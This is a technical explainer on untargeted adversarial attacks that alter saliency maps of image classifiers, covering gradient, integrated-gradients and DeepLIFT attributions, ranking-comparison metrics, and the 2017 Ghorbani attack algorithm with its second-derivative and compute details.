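# Untargeted attacks that scramble feature rankings in saliency maps

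## Saliency maps and ways to measure how much two of them differ

A saliency map, or attribution map, gives each input feature a score for its importance to one prediction by a classifier. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the map is usually displayed as a heatmap, with more important pixels shown brighter. People use these maps to check which features a network's decision depends on. If software labels a tissue sample malignant, a doctor may look first at the region with the highest scores, and may even take a biopsy there.

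An untargeted attack on a saliency map is a small change to the input that keeps the predicted label but changes the map as much as possible, without aiming for any particular new map. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) presented the first such attack, against three popular methods of computing a map, which were the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The altered images look the same to a person and get the same label, but the ranking of their pixels by importance changes greatly. The size of the change depends on the measure used, and the usual measures can give very different results for the same two maps.

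### The class score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class. Write $S_c(x)$ for the number that belongs to class $c$ when the input is $x$. The class with the highest number is the prediction. The softmax function then turns the numbers into probabilities,

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},$$

hence the name "pre-softmax score" (or logit) for $S_c$. Gradient methods can start from either quantity, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) note in their tutorial *Robust Explainability*. Ghorbani and colleagues start from the pre-softmax score of the predicted class.

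A good reason to use the class score instead of the probability is that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. When they generated images that a network would rate highly for a given class, using the probability made the images less clear. The derivative of the probability also depends on the other classes, since $\partial P_c/\partial x_i = P_c\,(\partial S_c/\partial x_i - \sum_j P_j\,\partial S_j/\partial x_i)$. A map of the probability therefore contains the gradients of every other class as well.

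### Simple gradient

Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Here the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score. The importance of pixel $i$ is then

$$a_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

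the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives together. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, of which Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in magnitude.

This method's weakness is that it describes the network only at the exact input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where the rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the simple gradient gives $x$ no importance, even though only $x$ could have raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is usually called saturation.

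### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get round saturation by looking at the whole way from a neutral input to the real one. The user picks a baseline $x'$, often a black image. The method follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies by the distance each pixel has travelled:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

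In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output. The scores always add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

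$$a_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The example gives 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the change in output.

A pixel whose value equals its baseline scores exactly zero, however the network uses it, because its value doesn't change between the baseline and the image. A black baseline therefore gives black pixels no importance. Ghorbani and colleagues used average images as their baselines instead.

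### DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, address the same saturation problem with a single backward pass. Their method, DeepLIFT, also needs a neutral input, which they call the reference.

1. Run the network on the reference input and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Run it on the real input and take the difference from the stored value at every neuron.
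3. Work backwards from the class score, giving each neuron a multiplier: its contribution to the change in the score, divided by its own change.
4. Multiply each pixel's multiplier by that pixel's difference from the reference.

A multiplier is a slope over a finite step, where a derivative is a slope over an infinitely small one. In a linear layer the multiplier is simply the weight. At a nonlinearity $f$ with input $z$ and reference input $\bar z$, the Rescale rule sets it to

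$$g = \frac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}.$$

When $z$ is very close to $\bar z$, the denominator is nearly zero, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient instead. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do under the chain rule. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the resulting attribution is the gradient formula with $g$ in place of the derivative at every nonlinearity, multiplied by $x_i - \bar x_i$.

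For the flat function above, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 at the reference to −1, and its output goes from 1 to 0, so $g$ is 0.5. The score of $x$ is again 1. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agree here but can differ in a deep network, because the product of average slopes generally differs from the average of their product. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well, especially in simple models. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT, unlike integrated gradients, can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function on every input.

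Another small example from Shrikumar and colleagues is directly relevant to attacks. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs zero until its input $x$ reaches 10, then rises. When $x$ moves from 9.99 to 10.01, the gradient jumps from 0 to 1, while the DeepLIFT score (with a reference of zero) and the integrated gradient both go from 0 to 0.01. A single unit is much simpler than a deep network, but the example shows how a map of gradients can change abruptly while the output hardly changes.

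### Normalised scores

Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute value of each raw score and divide by the total over the image:

$$I_i(x) = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}.$$

Dividing each score by the map's total makes the scores sum to one, so each is a share of the total importance. This matters when an attacker tries to lower the scores of the most important pixels. Suppose the attacker finds a change to the image that halves every score in the map. Without normalisation this would look like a success, even though the order of the pixels has not changed. After normalisation, the map is exactly what it was before the attack. The attacker can then lower the top pixels' scores only by raising other pixels relative to them.

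Ancona and colleagues observe that taking the absolute value hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. A pixel that lowers the class score by some amount ranks equal to one that raises it by the same amount.

### The budget

An attacker who could change the image without limit could easily change the map, so the attack is given a budget. The budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any one pixel, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. If $\delta$ is the change to the image, then $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$, usually written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. With a budget of 8, a pixel of brightness 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, a change of at most about 3% of the scale.

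Every pixel may change by the full amount allowed at once, so the total change can be large even when each pixel's change is too small to see. Other studies of adversarial images limit the number of altered pixels or the Euclidean length of $\delta$. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the per-pixel limit because it tightly controls how much individual features can change. They then look for the $\delta$ within this limit that maximises the difference between $I(x)$ and $I(x+\delta)$ without changing the label.

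The difference between two saliency maps can be measured in several ways. The 2017 attack algorithm needs smooth quantities to optimise, so it uses counterparts of two of the measures below, top-k intersection and centre-of-mass shift. To evaluate the result, researchers have mostly compared feature rankings. *Rethinking Robustness (2025)* lists top-k intersection, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau.

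### Top-k intersection and its chance level

The top-$k$ intersection is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels before the perturbation that are still among the $k$ highest-scoring after it. It is 1 if the two sets contain the same pixels, in any order, and 0 if they have none in common.

Two unrelated maps would still overlap a little. If the second top set were drawn at random from the $n$ pixels of the image, each pixel in the first set would have a $k/n$ chance of being in it, so the expected intersection is $k/n$. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so for $k = 1{,}000$ the chance level is about 2%, or 20 pixels. The chance level is far higher on small images. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total, so chance alone would give a top-100 intersection of about 10%.

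Statisticians who study the selection of features have a correction for this. With an overlap of $r$ pixels, the consistency index is

$$\frac{rn-k^2}{k(n-k)},$$

which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical sets. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records (2014)* applies it to predictors chosen from repeated samples of patient data, and *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection (2024)*, which calls it Kuncheva's index, counts it among the two most widely accepted measures of its kind. For the large image the correction hardly matters: a raw intersection of 30% becomes 0.29. For CIFAR-10 with $k=100$ it becomes 0.22.

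### Rank correlation

Rank correlation compares the complete orderings. Let $R_i$ be the rank of pixel $i$ before the perturbation and $R'_i$ its rank after. Spearman's rho is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's tau works with pairs of pixels. A pair is concordant if the same pixel of the two ranks higher in both maps, and discordant if they have changed places. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

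$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Both measures are 1 for identical orderings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. These formulas assume that no two pixels have equal scores. Software has corrections for ties, and these corrections matter when a map has many exact zeros.

Rho squares changes in rank, so one long move counts for much more than many short ones. Because tau reacts more to short moves, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a study of tabular data, uses it for single explanations and keeps rho for overall trends. When two neighbours in the ranking swap places, tau falls $(n+1)/3$ times as much as rho.

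Top-k intersection and rank correlation can give nearly opposite results, because on a large image nearly all of the ranking lies outside the top k. Suppose that in the image of 50,176 pixels, the 1,000 top-ranked pixels swap ranks with the next 1,000, with each block keeping its internal order, and nothing else moves. The top-1,000 intersection is then zero, but rho is 0.9999. If instead the top 1,000 keep their ranks and all the rest are shuffled at random, the intersection is 100% but rho is only about 0.06.

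Top-k intersection and tau can disagree on real data. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, attacked the integrated-gradients maps of ordinarily trained networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the top-100 intersection was 47% and tau was 0.18. On a collection of flower photographs, the top-1,000 intersection was 8% and tau was 0.50. The flower maps thus changed much more as measured by intersection, but the digit maps changed much more as measured by tau. The digits' black background may be part of the cause, since it fills most of the ranking with pixels that hardly matter, so their order means little.

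### Centre-of-mass shift

None of these measures depends on where a pixel lies in the image. The centre of mass does. It is the average pixel position, with each position weighted by its score:

$$C(x) = \sum_{i,j} I_{ij}(x)\,(i,j).$$

The centre-of-mass shift is the straight-line distance, in pixels, between the two maps' centres of mass. Each centre is the sum of the pixel positions weighted by their saliency scores, which is a true average only because the scores sum to one. The image size should be reported with the shift, since ten pixels is about a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but less than a twentieth of the width of a 224-pixel image.

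### Five pixels in a row

A toy image shows how the measures behave. It has five pixels in a row, with saliency scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. The centre of mass of these scores is at position 2.23. The table gives three maps that a perturbation might produce.

| Scores afterwards | Top-2 intersection | Rho | Tau | Centre shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38, 0.14, 0.26, 0.13, 0.09 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
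| 0.38, 0.14, 0.09, 0.13, 0.26 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.10, 0.14, 0.16, 0.28, 0.32 | 0% | −1 | −1 | 1.35 |

In the first map, the second and third pixels have swapped ranks. Two ranks are off by one, so the squared differences sum to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. One of the ten pairs is discordant, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A person looking at the heatmap would see a bright spot move by one pixel. But the top-2 intersection fell from 100% to 50%. Its chance level in such a small image is 40%, so a reader who saw only that number might think the two maps were almost unrelated. With $k=3$, the intersection would have stayed at 100%.

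The second map has the same top-2 intersection, but its new bright spot is at the far end of the row. Top-k intersection treats a shift to a neighbouring pixel the same as a shift across the whole map. From 2023, critics addressed this with measures that count neighbouring pixels. In the third map the order is exactly reversed, and every measure shows a large difference.

The centre of mass can also stay the same when the ranking changes. Suppose the scores in a different map change from 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.08, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.40. The middle pixel falls from first place to last, but the centre does not move because the importance spreads evenly to both sides.

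### Why rho and tau are not on one scale

Tau is lower than rho in the first two rows of the table, as it usually is. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives the expected values of both for pairs of normally distributed quantities with an ordinary correlation of $r$. The expected value of tau is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, and that of rho tends to $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$ for large samples.

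| Ordinary correlation | Expected rho | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

A rho of 0.48 in one paper and a tau of 0.33 in another may describe the same amount of agreement. Saliency scores are not normally distributed, and no exact conversion exists for them. Xu and colleagues also give limits that hold for any data. In a long ranking with a tau of 0.5, rho can range from 0.25 to 0.875.

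The literature switched early from Spearman's rho, which Ghorbani and colleagues report, to Kendall's tau. Chen and colleagues made the change because they found that rho "often produces too high correlations" on two of their image collections, traffic signs and flowers, and did not fit what they saw in the maps. They add that tau was consistently lower, but this alone is no reason to prefer it, since tau is usually lower than rho for any two maps that broadly agree. Their better argument is that tau matched visual inspection more closely, but they report this only as an impression, without figures.

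## The attack of 2017: lowering the top pixels or moving the centre of the map

Ghorbani and colleagues report most of their results as Spearman's rho and top-k intersection, but each of the two versions of their attack optimises a smoother quantity instead, and the ranking changes as a by-product. Later attacks targeted rank correlation directly.

The problem they set themselves is

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad \arg\max_c S_c(x+\delta)=\arg\max_c S_c(x).$$

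Here $D$ is the attacker's chosen measure of the difference between two maps. The first constraint enforces the perturbation budget, and the second keeps the predicted label the same. The attack does not change the network, but the attacker must know its weights because the method uses derivatives computed through the whole network.

### Why the attack does not optimise the ranking directly

As an example of $D$, Ghorbani and colleagues suggest the number of top-k pixels that drop out of the top k. This is the natural choice, but it has no useful gradient because it changes only when a pixel enters or leaves the top k. Take the row of five pixels from the previous section, with scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. If a small change to the image lowers the second score from 0.25 to 0.24, or even to 0.20, the top-2 intersection stays at 100%. It falls to 50% when the second pixel drops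 below the third, and then stays at 50%.

The intersection is therefore a step function of the image. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the attacker cannot use it to choose which pixels to change. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau have the same problem because they depend only on the ranks of the scores.

Ghorbani and colleagues therefore use a surrogate objective, a differentiable quantity that they expect to move together with the one they care about. Their top-k attack maximises

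$$D_{\text{top-}k}(\tilde x) = -\sum_{i\in B} I_i(\tilde x),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image and $B$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in the original image. The set $B$ never changes during the attack. Maximising this quantity means lowering the share of the total importance that the original top pixels hold. Their mass-centre attack maximises the distance between the two maps' centres of mass,

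$$D_{\text{centre}}(\tilde x) = \|C(\tilde x)-C(x)\|_2 ,$$

because, they argue, the centre of a heatmap often captures the user's attention.

Neither surrogate follows the ranking exactly. The table compares two possible outcomes for the five-pixel row.

| Scores | Share of original top 2 | Top-2 intersection | Rho | Centre shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.65 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
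| 0.21, 0.205, 0.20, 0.195, 0.19 | 0.415 | 100% | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.46, 0.16, 0.17, 0.12, 0.09 | 0.62 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The second map is nearly flat, but its pixels are in exactly the original order. It scores far higher on both surrogates than the third map, in which the order has changed. So an attack could in principle make a lot of progress on its objective without changing the ranking. Measurements on real images show that the rankings do change a great deal in practice, but a surrogate's value alone is not evidence of that.

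If none of the original top $k$ pixels remains in the top $k$, then $k$ other pixels each score at least as high as any of them, so the original set holds at most half of the total importance. The attack must therefore push the share in $B$ to 0.5 or lower to bring the intersection to zero, but the flat map shows that this isn't sufficient.

Later papers have not always kept the measure separate from its surrogate. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) reports a "top-k intersection" but defines it as the summed normalised score of the original top set, which is the attack's objective, not a count of pixels. The flat map above scores 0.415 by that definition and 100% by a count.

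*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) restates the top-k attack as a minimisation under the same two constraints. Its text describes the 2017 objective correctly, but its formula adds up the original scores of the pixels that rank highest in the altered image. Those scores are fixed, so the alteration could affect the sum only by changing which pixels are chosen. An attacker who took the formula literally would again have an objective that stays flat and then jumps when the choice of pixels changes.

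Ghorbani and colleagues also describe a variant that moves importance into a chosen region of the image, and a one-step attack on influence functions, which score training examples instead of pixels.

### The algorithm

Both versions use the same loop and differ only in $D$.

1. Compute the map of the original image $x$ and store the set $B$ or the centre $C(x)$. Set $x^0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels of the current image.
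3. Move every pixel up or down by a fixed step $\alpha$, according to the sign of its component of the gradient: $x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla D(x^{p-1})\big)$.
4. Clip every pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $P$ altered images.
6. Among those $P$ images, discard the ones with a different label and return the one with the largest $D$.

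Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 iterations with a step of 0.5. With a budget of 8, a pixel that always moves the same way reaches its limit after 16 iterations. The remaining iterations give pixels time to reverse direction as the gradient changes. Moving from one limit to the other takes 32 iterations.

The signed step in step 3 suits a per-pixel budget. For a small step $s$, the objective rises by about $\sum_j s_j\,\partial D/\partial x_j$. If no component of $s$ may exceed $\alpha$ in size, this sum is largest when every component has size $\alpha$ and the same sign as its derivative. The step therefore changes each pixel by $\alpha$, however small its derivative, unless the derivative is exactly zero.

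The published algorithm for the mass-centre attack does not address a problem at the first step. The two centres coincide at the original image, and a distance has no gradient where it is zero, just as $|z|$ has none at $z=0$. Squaring the distance doesn't help, because the squared distance has zero gradient there. Any small discrepancy between the centres is enough to start the attack. For instance, the attacker can perturb the starting image at random, or compute the stored centre with the original network and the moving centre with the smoothed network described below.

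Under a per-pixel limit, the clipping in step 4 gives the nearest image within the budget, an operation called projection. Wang and colleagues, who adapted the code that Ghorbani and colleagues released, nevertheless say they replaced clipping with projection "to bound the norm of the total perturbation". This change would have made no difference if the released code had clipped as step 4 describes. The code probably clipped in some other way, though Wang and colleagues do not explain how. The printed algorithm also has no step that keeps brightness between 0 and 255, which an implementation needs to produce a valid image.

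### What protects the label

The objective depends only on the map, not on the label, so steps 2 to 4 move the image in whichever direction changes the map fastest, even across the boundary to another class. Only the selection in step 6 enforces the second constraint. If the image crosses a boundary at iteration 20 and never comes back, the attacker can choose only from the first 19 images, and the other 281 are useless. If the label changes at the first iteration and stays changed, the algorithm has nothing to return.

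The selection also preserves only the predicted label, so a perturbation that cut the network's confidence from 99% to 51% would pass. In the paper's three opening examples, however, the network's confidence in its prediction rose.

An attacker can instead hold the output steady during the search. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, do this in an attack with a different goal, which is to make the map of one image look like a target map $h^t$ of their choice. They minimise

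$$\|h(\tilde x)-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(\tilde x)-g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the map, $g$ is the vector of the network's outputs and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. The second term penalises every change in the outputs, so the search is under constant pressure to leave the prediction alone. On 100 images for each of six methods of computing maps, the label never changed, and the median change in the output was of the order of 0.001. The same penalty would fit an untargeted attack. It costs the attacker some freedom, since a search that only has to keep the label may let the probabilities drift.

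Choosing which image to return needs no gradient, so the choice can use measures that the gradient steps cannot. In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2020) keep the top-k objective for the steps but return the image whose top k shares the fewest pixels with the original top k. This is a sensible repair, because the image with the lowest summed score may not have the lowest intersection. But their listing omits the label check, so as printed it could return an image that the network classifies differently.

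Chen and colleagues also use the top-k attack. They ran it three times on each test image and kept the result with the lowest Kendall's tau. They repeated it because the attack was unstable on graphics processors, which do not always add numbers in the same order. The signed step may make this worse, because a rounding error can flip the sign of a gradient component that is close to zero, and the pixel then moves a full step in the opposite direction.

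Published attacks with the same name also use different settings. The table gives budgets and step sizes on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column gives the number of iterations it takes to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

| Attack | Images | k | Budget | Step | Iterations | Iterations to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 8 | 0.5 | 300 | 32 |
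| Chen and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 200 | 76.5 | 2.55 | 100 | 60 |
| Chen and colleagues | Clothing | 100 | 25.5 | 2.55 | 100 | 20 |
| Chen and colleagues | Traffic signs | 100 | 8 | 1 | 50 | 16 |
| Chen and colleagues | Flowers | 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 100 | 16 |
| Gu and colleagues | Traffic signs | 15 | varied | a tenth of the budget | 300 | 20 |

The attack on digits has a budget of 30% of the brightness scale, which is a visible change, and its run is short for that range. A pixel could cross the range less than twice, compared with more than nine times in the 2017 settings. Chen and colleagues' digit and flower maps, whose intersection and tau disagreed in the previous section, were therefore attacked with budgets that differed by a factor of almost ten. The digit attack also lowered the top 200 pixels, while the reported intersection was for the top 100.

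### Why the attack needs second derivatives

A simple-gradient map consists of first derivatives of the class score. To find out how the map changes when a pixel changes, the attacker has to differentiate again. The result is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j},$$

whose entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel $i$ changes when pixel $j$ changes.

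Written out for an image with one value per pixel, the gradient of the top-k objective is short. Let $s_i$ be the sign of $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, let $T=\sum_i|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$ be the map's total before normalisation, and let $I_B$ be the share of importance that the set $B$ currently holds. The quotient rule then gives

$$\nabla D_{\text{top-}k}=-\frac{1}{T}\,H u,\qquad u_i=\begin{cases}s_i\,(1-I_B)& i\in B\\ -s_i\,I_B & i\notin B.\end{cases}$$

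If the top pixels hold 20% of the importance, each of them gets a weight of 0.8 and, because of the normalisation, every other pixel gets a weight of −0.2. The step therefore lowers the gradients inside $B$ and raises the others, as an attack on shares must do.

The mass-centre attack has the same form with other weights. Let $v$ be the unit vector that points from the original centre to the current one, and let $q_i$ be the position of pixel $i$. Then

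$$\nabla D_{\text{centre}}=\frac{1}{T}\,H u,\qquad u_i=s_i\,\big(q_i-C(\tilde x)\big)\cdot v .$$

Each pixel's weight is proportional to its distance from the current centre, measured along the direction in which the centre has already moved. Pixels ahead of the centre get positive weights and pixels behind it get negative ones, so the attack keeps pushing the centre in the same direction, even if it could move farther in another. In the five-pixel row, the centre starts at 2.23, so it could move up to 2.77 to the right but only 1.23 to the left.

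In both cases the attacker needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which takes one more backward pass through the computation that produced the gradient. The attacker never has to compute the full Hessian, which would have about 23 billion entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values).

### ReLU networks and the softplus substitution

For many networks, $Hu$ is zero. A ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is therefore piecewise linear. Within each piece, the gradient of the class score is constant, so the simple-gradient map doesn't change. The map changes abruptly when the image crosses into another piece.

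The map is therefore also a piecewise constant function of the image, which gives the attacker the same problem as the top-k intersection. The map can change drastically over a small distance, but its derivative is zero at almost every point, so the signed step is zero and the image doesn't change.

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* describes the kink in a way that suggests the remedy. In that 2020 paper, the second derivative of a ReLU is a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero with an area of 1. The curvature is all there, but in a place where an ordinary computation never finds it. Spreading the spike out a little makes it visible. Ghorbani and colleagues do this by replacing every ReLU with a softplus while they compute the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues write the function with an adjustable sharpness $\beta$:

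$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

Its first and second derivatives are

$$\sigma(\beta z)\quad\text{and}\quad \beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big),\qquad\text{with}\quad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

The first derivative of the softplus rises smoothly from 0 to 1, while that of the ReLU jumps at zero. The second derivative of the softplus is a bump centred on zero, with height $\beta/4$ and area 1. As $\beta$ grows, the bump narrows towards the spike in the ReLU's second derivative, and the softplus approaches the ReLU.

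| $\beta$ | Largest gap from ReLU | Second derivative at $z=0$ | Second derivative at $z=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | practically 0 |

When $\beta$ is 1, the attacker gets a usable signal from neurons far from their kinks, but the smoothed network may behave quite differently from the real one. Raising $\beta$ to 100 makes the two networks nearly coincide, but then only neurons very close to their kinks contribute to the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues mention softplus but don't specify $\beta$.

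The attacker uses the smoothed network only to compute the perturbation, then tries it on the original ReLU network, whose map is the one a user would see. Ghorbani and colleagues state that images made this way are effective against the original network, and Dombrowski and colleagues test theirs in the same way. However, the perturbation is not guaranteed to work as well on the ReLU network, and if it works less well, the attack makes that network's maps look more stable than they are.

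The final selection also depends on which network supplies the map. Gu and colleagues say that they use the softplus network's map throughout, so they choose the best image by its effect on this substitute. Choosing by the original network's map would require computing one more map per iteration, but it would pick the image that most damages the map the attack is meant to change.

Their case is also unusual because class activation mapping, the method they attack, uses no derivatives. It builds its heatmap from a weighted sum of the activations in the last convolutional layer. For a ReLU network, this map is piecewise linear, so its gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero. An attacker can follow that gradient using only first derivatives, so replacing ReLU with softplus is convenient but not necessary.

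### Integrated gradients

For integrated gradients, the image appears twice in the formula. It is the end of the path and also a factor in front of the average. Write $\Delta_i=x_i-x'_i$ for the distance of pixel $i$ from the baseline, and $x^{(k)}=x'+\tfrac{k}{m}\Delta$ for the path points. Differentiating the sum with respect to pixel $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j}=\underbrace{[i=j]\;\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial S_c(x^{(k)})}{\partial x_i}}_{\text{from the factor in front}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{\Delta_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{k}{m}\,H_{ij}\big(x^{(k)}\big)}_{\text{from the path}},$$

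where $[i=j]$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same pixel and 0 otherwise.

The second part averages Hessians along the whole path, each weighted by $k/m$ because the baseline stays fixed. When the attacker moves the image, a point halfway along the path moves half as far, and a point near the baseline hardly moves. A perturbation at the full budget therefore moves points on the path by about half that budget on average.

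In a ReLU network, the second part is zero almost everywhere, as explained above, but the first part is not. Ghorbani and colleagues write that the gradient of their objective is always zero in such networks, which is true for the simple gradient. With integrated gradients, the attacker still gets a nonzero gradient, but it can be badly wrong.

The saturating function from the previous section, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, shows how. With a baseline of 0, the score of $x$ at $x=2$ is 1, and it stays at 1 if $x$ rises further, so its true slope is zero. Differentiating the sum in software gives only the first part, the average gradient, which is about 0.5. The missing −0.5 comes from the kink at $x=1$, halfway along the path. Replacing the ReLU with a softplus recovers this part if the path points are close enough to sample the bump. With 100 points, they are 0.02 apart, which is close enough for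 a $\beta$ of 10, but with a $\beta$ of 1,000 most bumps would fall between two points.

To train networks against this kind of attack, Chen and colleagues had to differentiate integrated gradients, which requires second derivatives. They computed these with TensorFlow, a software library that computes derivatives automatically. They suspected that the second derivatives might be numerically unstable in deep networks, and they saw training become more erratic as depth increased.

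### DeepLIFT

Ghorbani and colleagues state that both attacks apply to DeepLIFT too, but their paper does not write out how to differentiate it. The formula that Ancona and colleagues proved, in which a multiplier $g$ takes the place of each nonlinearity's derivative, shows what the calculation involves. The multiplier depends on the neuron's input $z$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}=\frac{f'(z)-g}{z-\bar z},$$

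where $\bar z$ is the neuron's input for the reference image. This contains only first derivatives of $f$, so it doesn't vanish automatically for a ReLU. Suppose a neuron's input is −1 for the reference and 2 for the image. The multiplier is then 2/3 and its derivative is (1 − 2/3)/3 = 1/9. If both inputs are on the same side of zero, the multiplier is constant at 0 or 1 and the derivative is zero.

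An attacker can therefore get a gradient from a ReLU network without using softplus. Every neuron that is on for the image and off for the reference, or the reverse, contributes to it. DeepLIFT also multiplies by $x_i-\bar x_i$, which adds a term like the first one for integrated gradients. Where $z$ is so close to $\bar z$ that Shrikumar and colleagues switch to the ordinary gradient, the attacker again needs second derivatives.

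Ancona and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT is easy to implement by overriding the gradient that the library uses for each nonlinearity. This is enough to compute a map, but an attack must also differentiate the map, and on this second pass the library would apply the override again where it should use the true derivative. The resulting direction may still work, even though it is not the gradient of the objective.

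### Computing cost

Each iteration of the attack on the simple gradient needs one gradient-of-gradient evaluation, which takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary gradient. Attacking integrated gradients needs one evaluation per iteration at every point on the path. Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 points, so a run of 300 iterations takes 30,000 evaluations per image. They tested 512 ImageNet images.

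| Map | Evaluations per iteration | Per image | For 512 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 1 | 300 | 153,600 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 300 | 153,600 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 30,000 | 15.4 million |

The last column covers one version of the attack at one budget, so a full comparison multiplies it by the number of versions and the number of budgets. DeepLIFT also needs a pass on the reference image, but only once. Checking the label adds one forward pass per iteration, which is negligible next to the rest. A graphics processor with enough memory can handle many path points at once, but the 300 iterations must run one after another because each starts from the result of the last.

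Later researchers used fewer evaluations per attack. Wang and colleagues ran 50 iterations with 50 path points, or 2,500 evaluations per image, a twelfth of the 2017 figure. Chen and colleagues ran an attack on every training image at every step of training, and found that this took up most of their time. They cut the path to at most 10 points inside the attack and kept 50 for updating the network. Even so, their digit classifier trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 50 images, with 40 attack iterations per image, which comes to about 2 billion evaluations.

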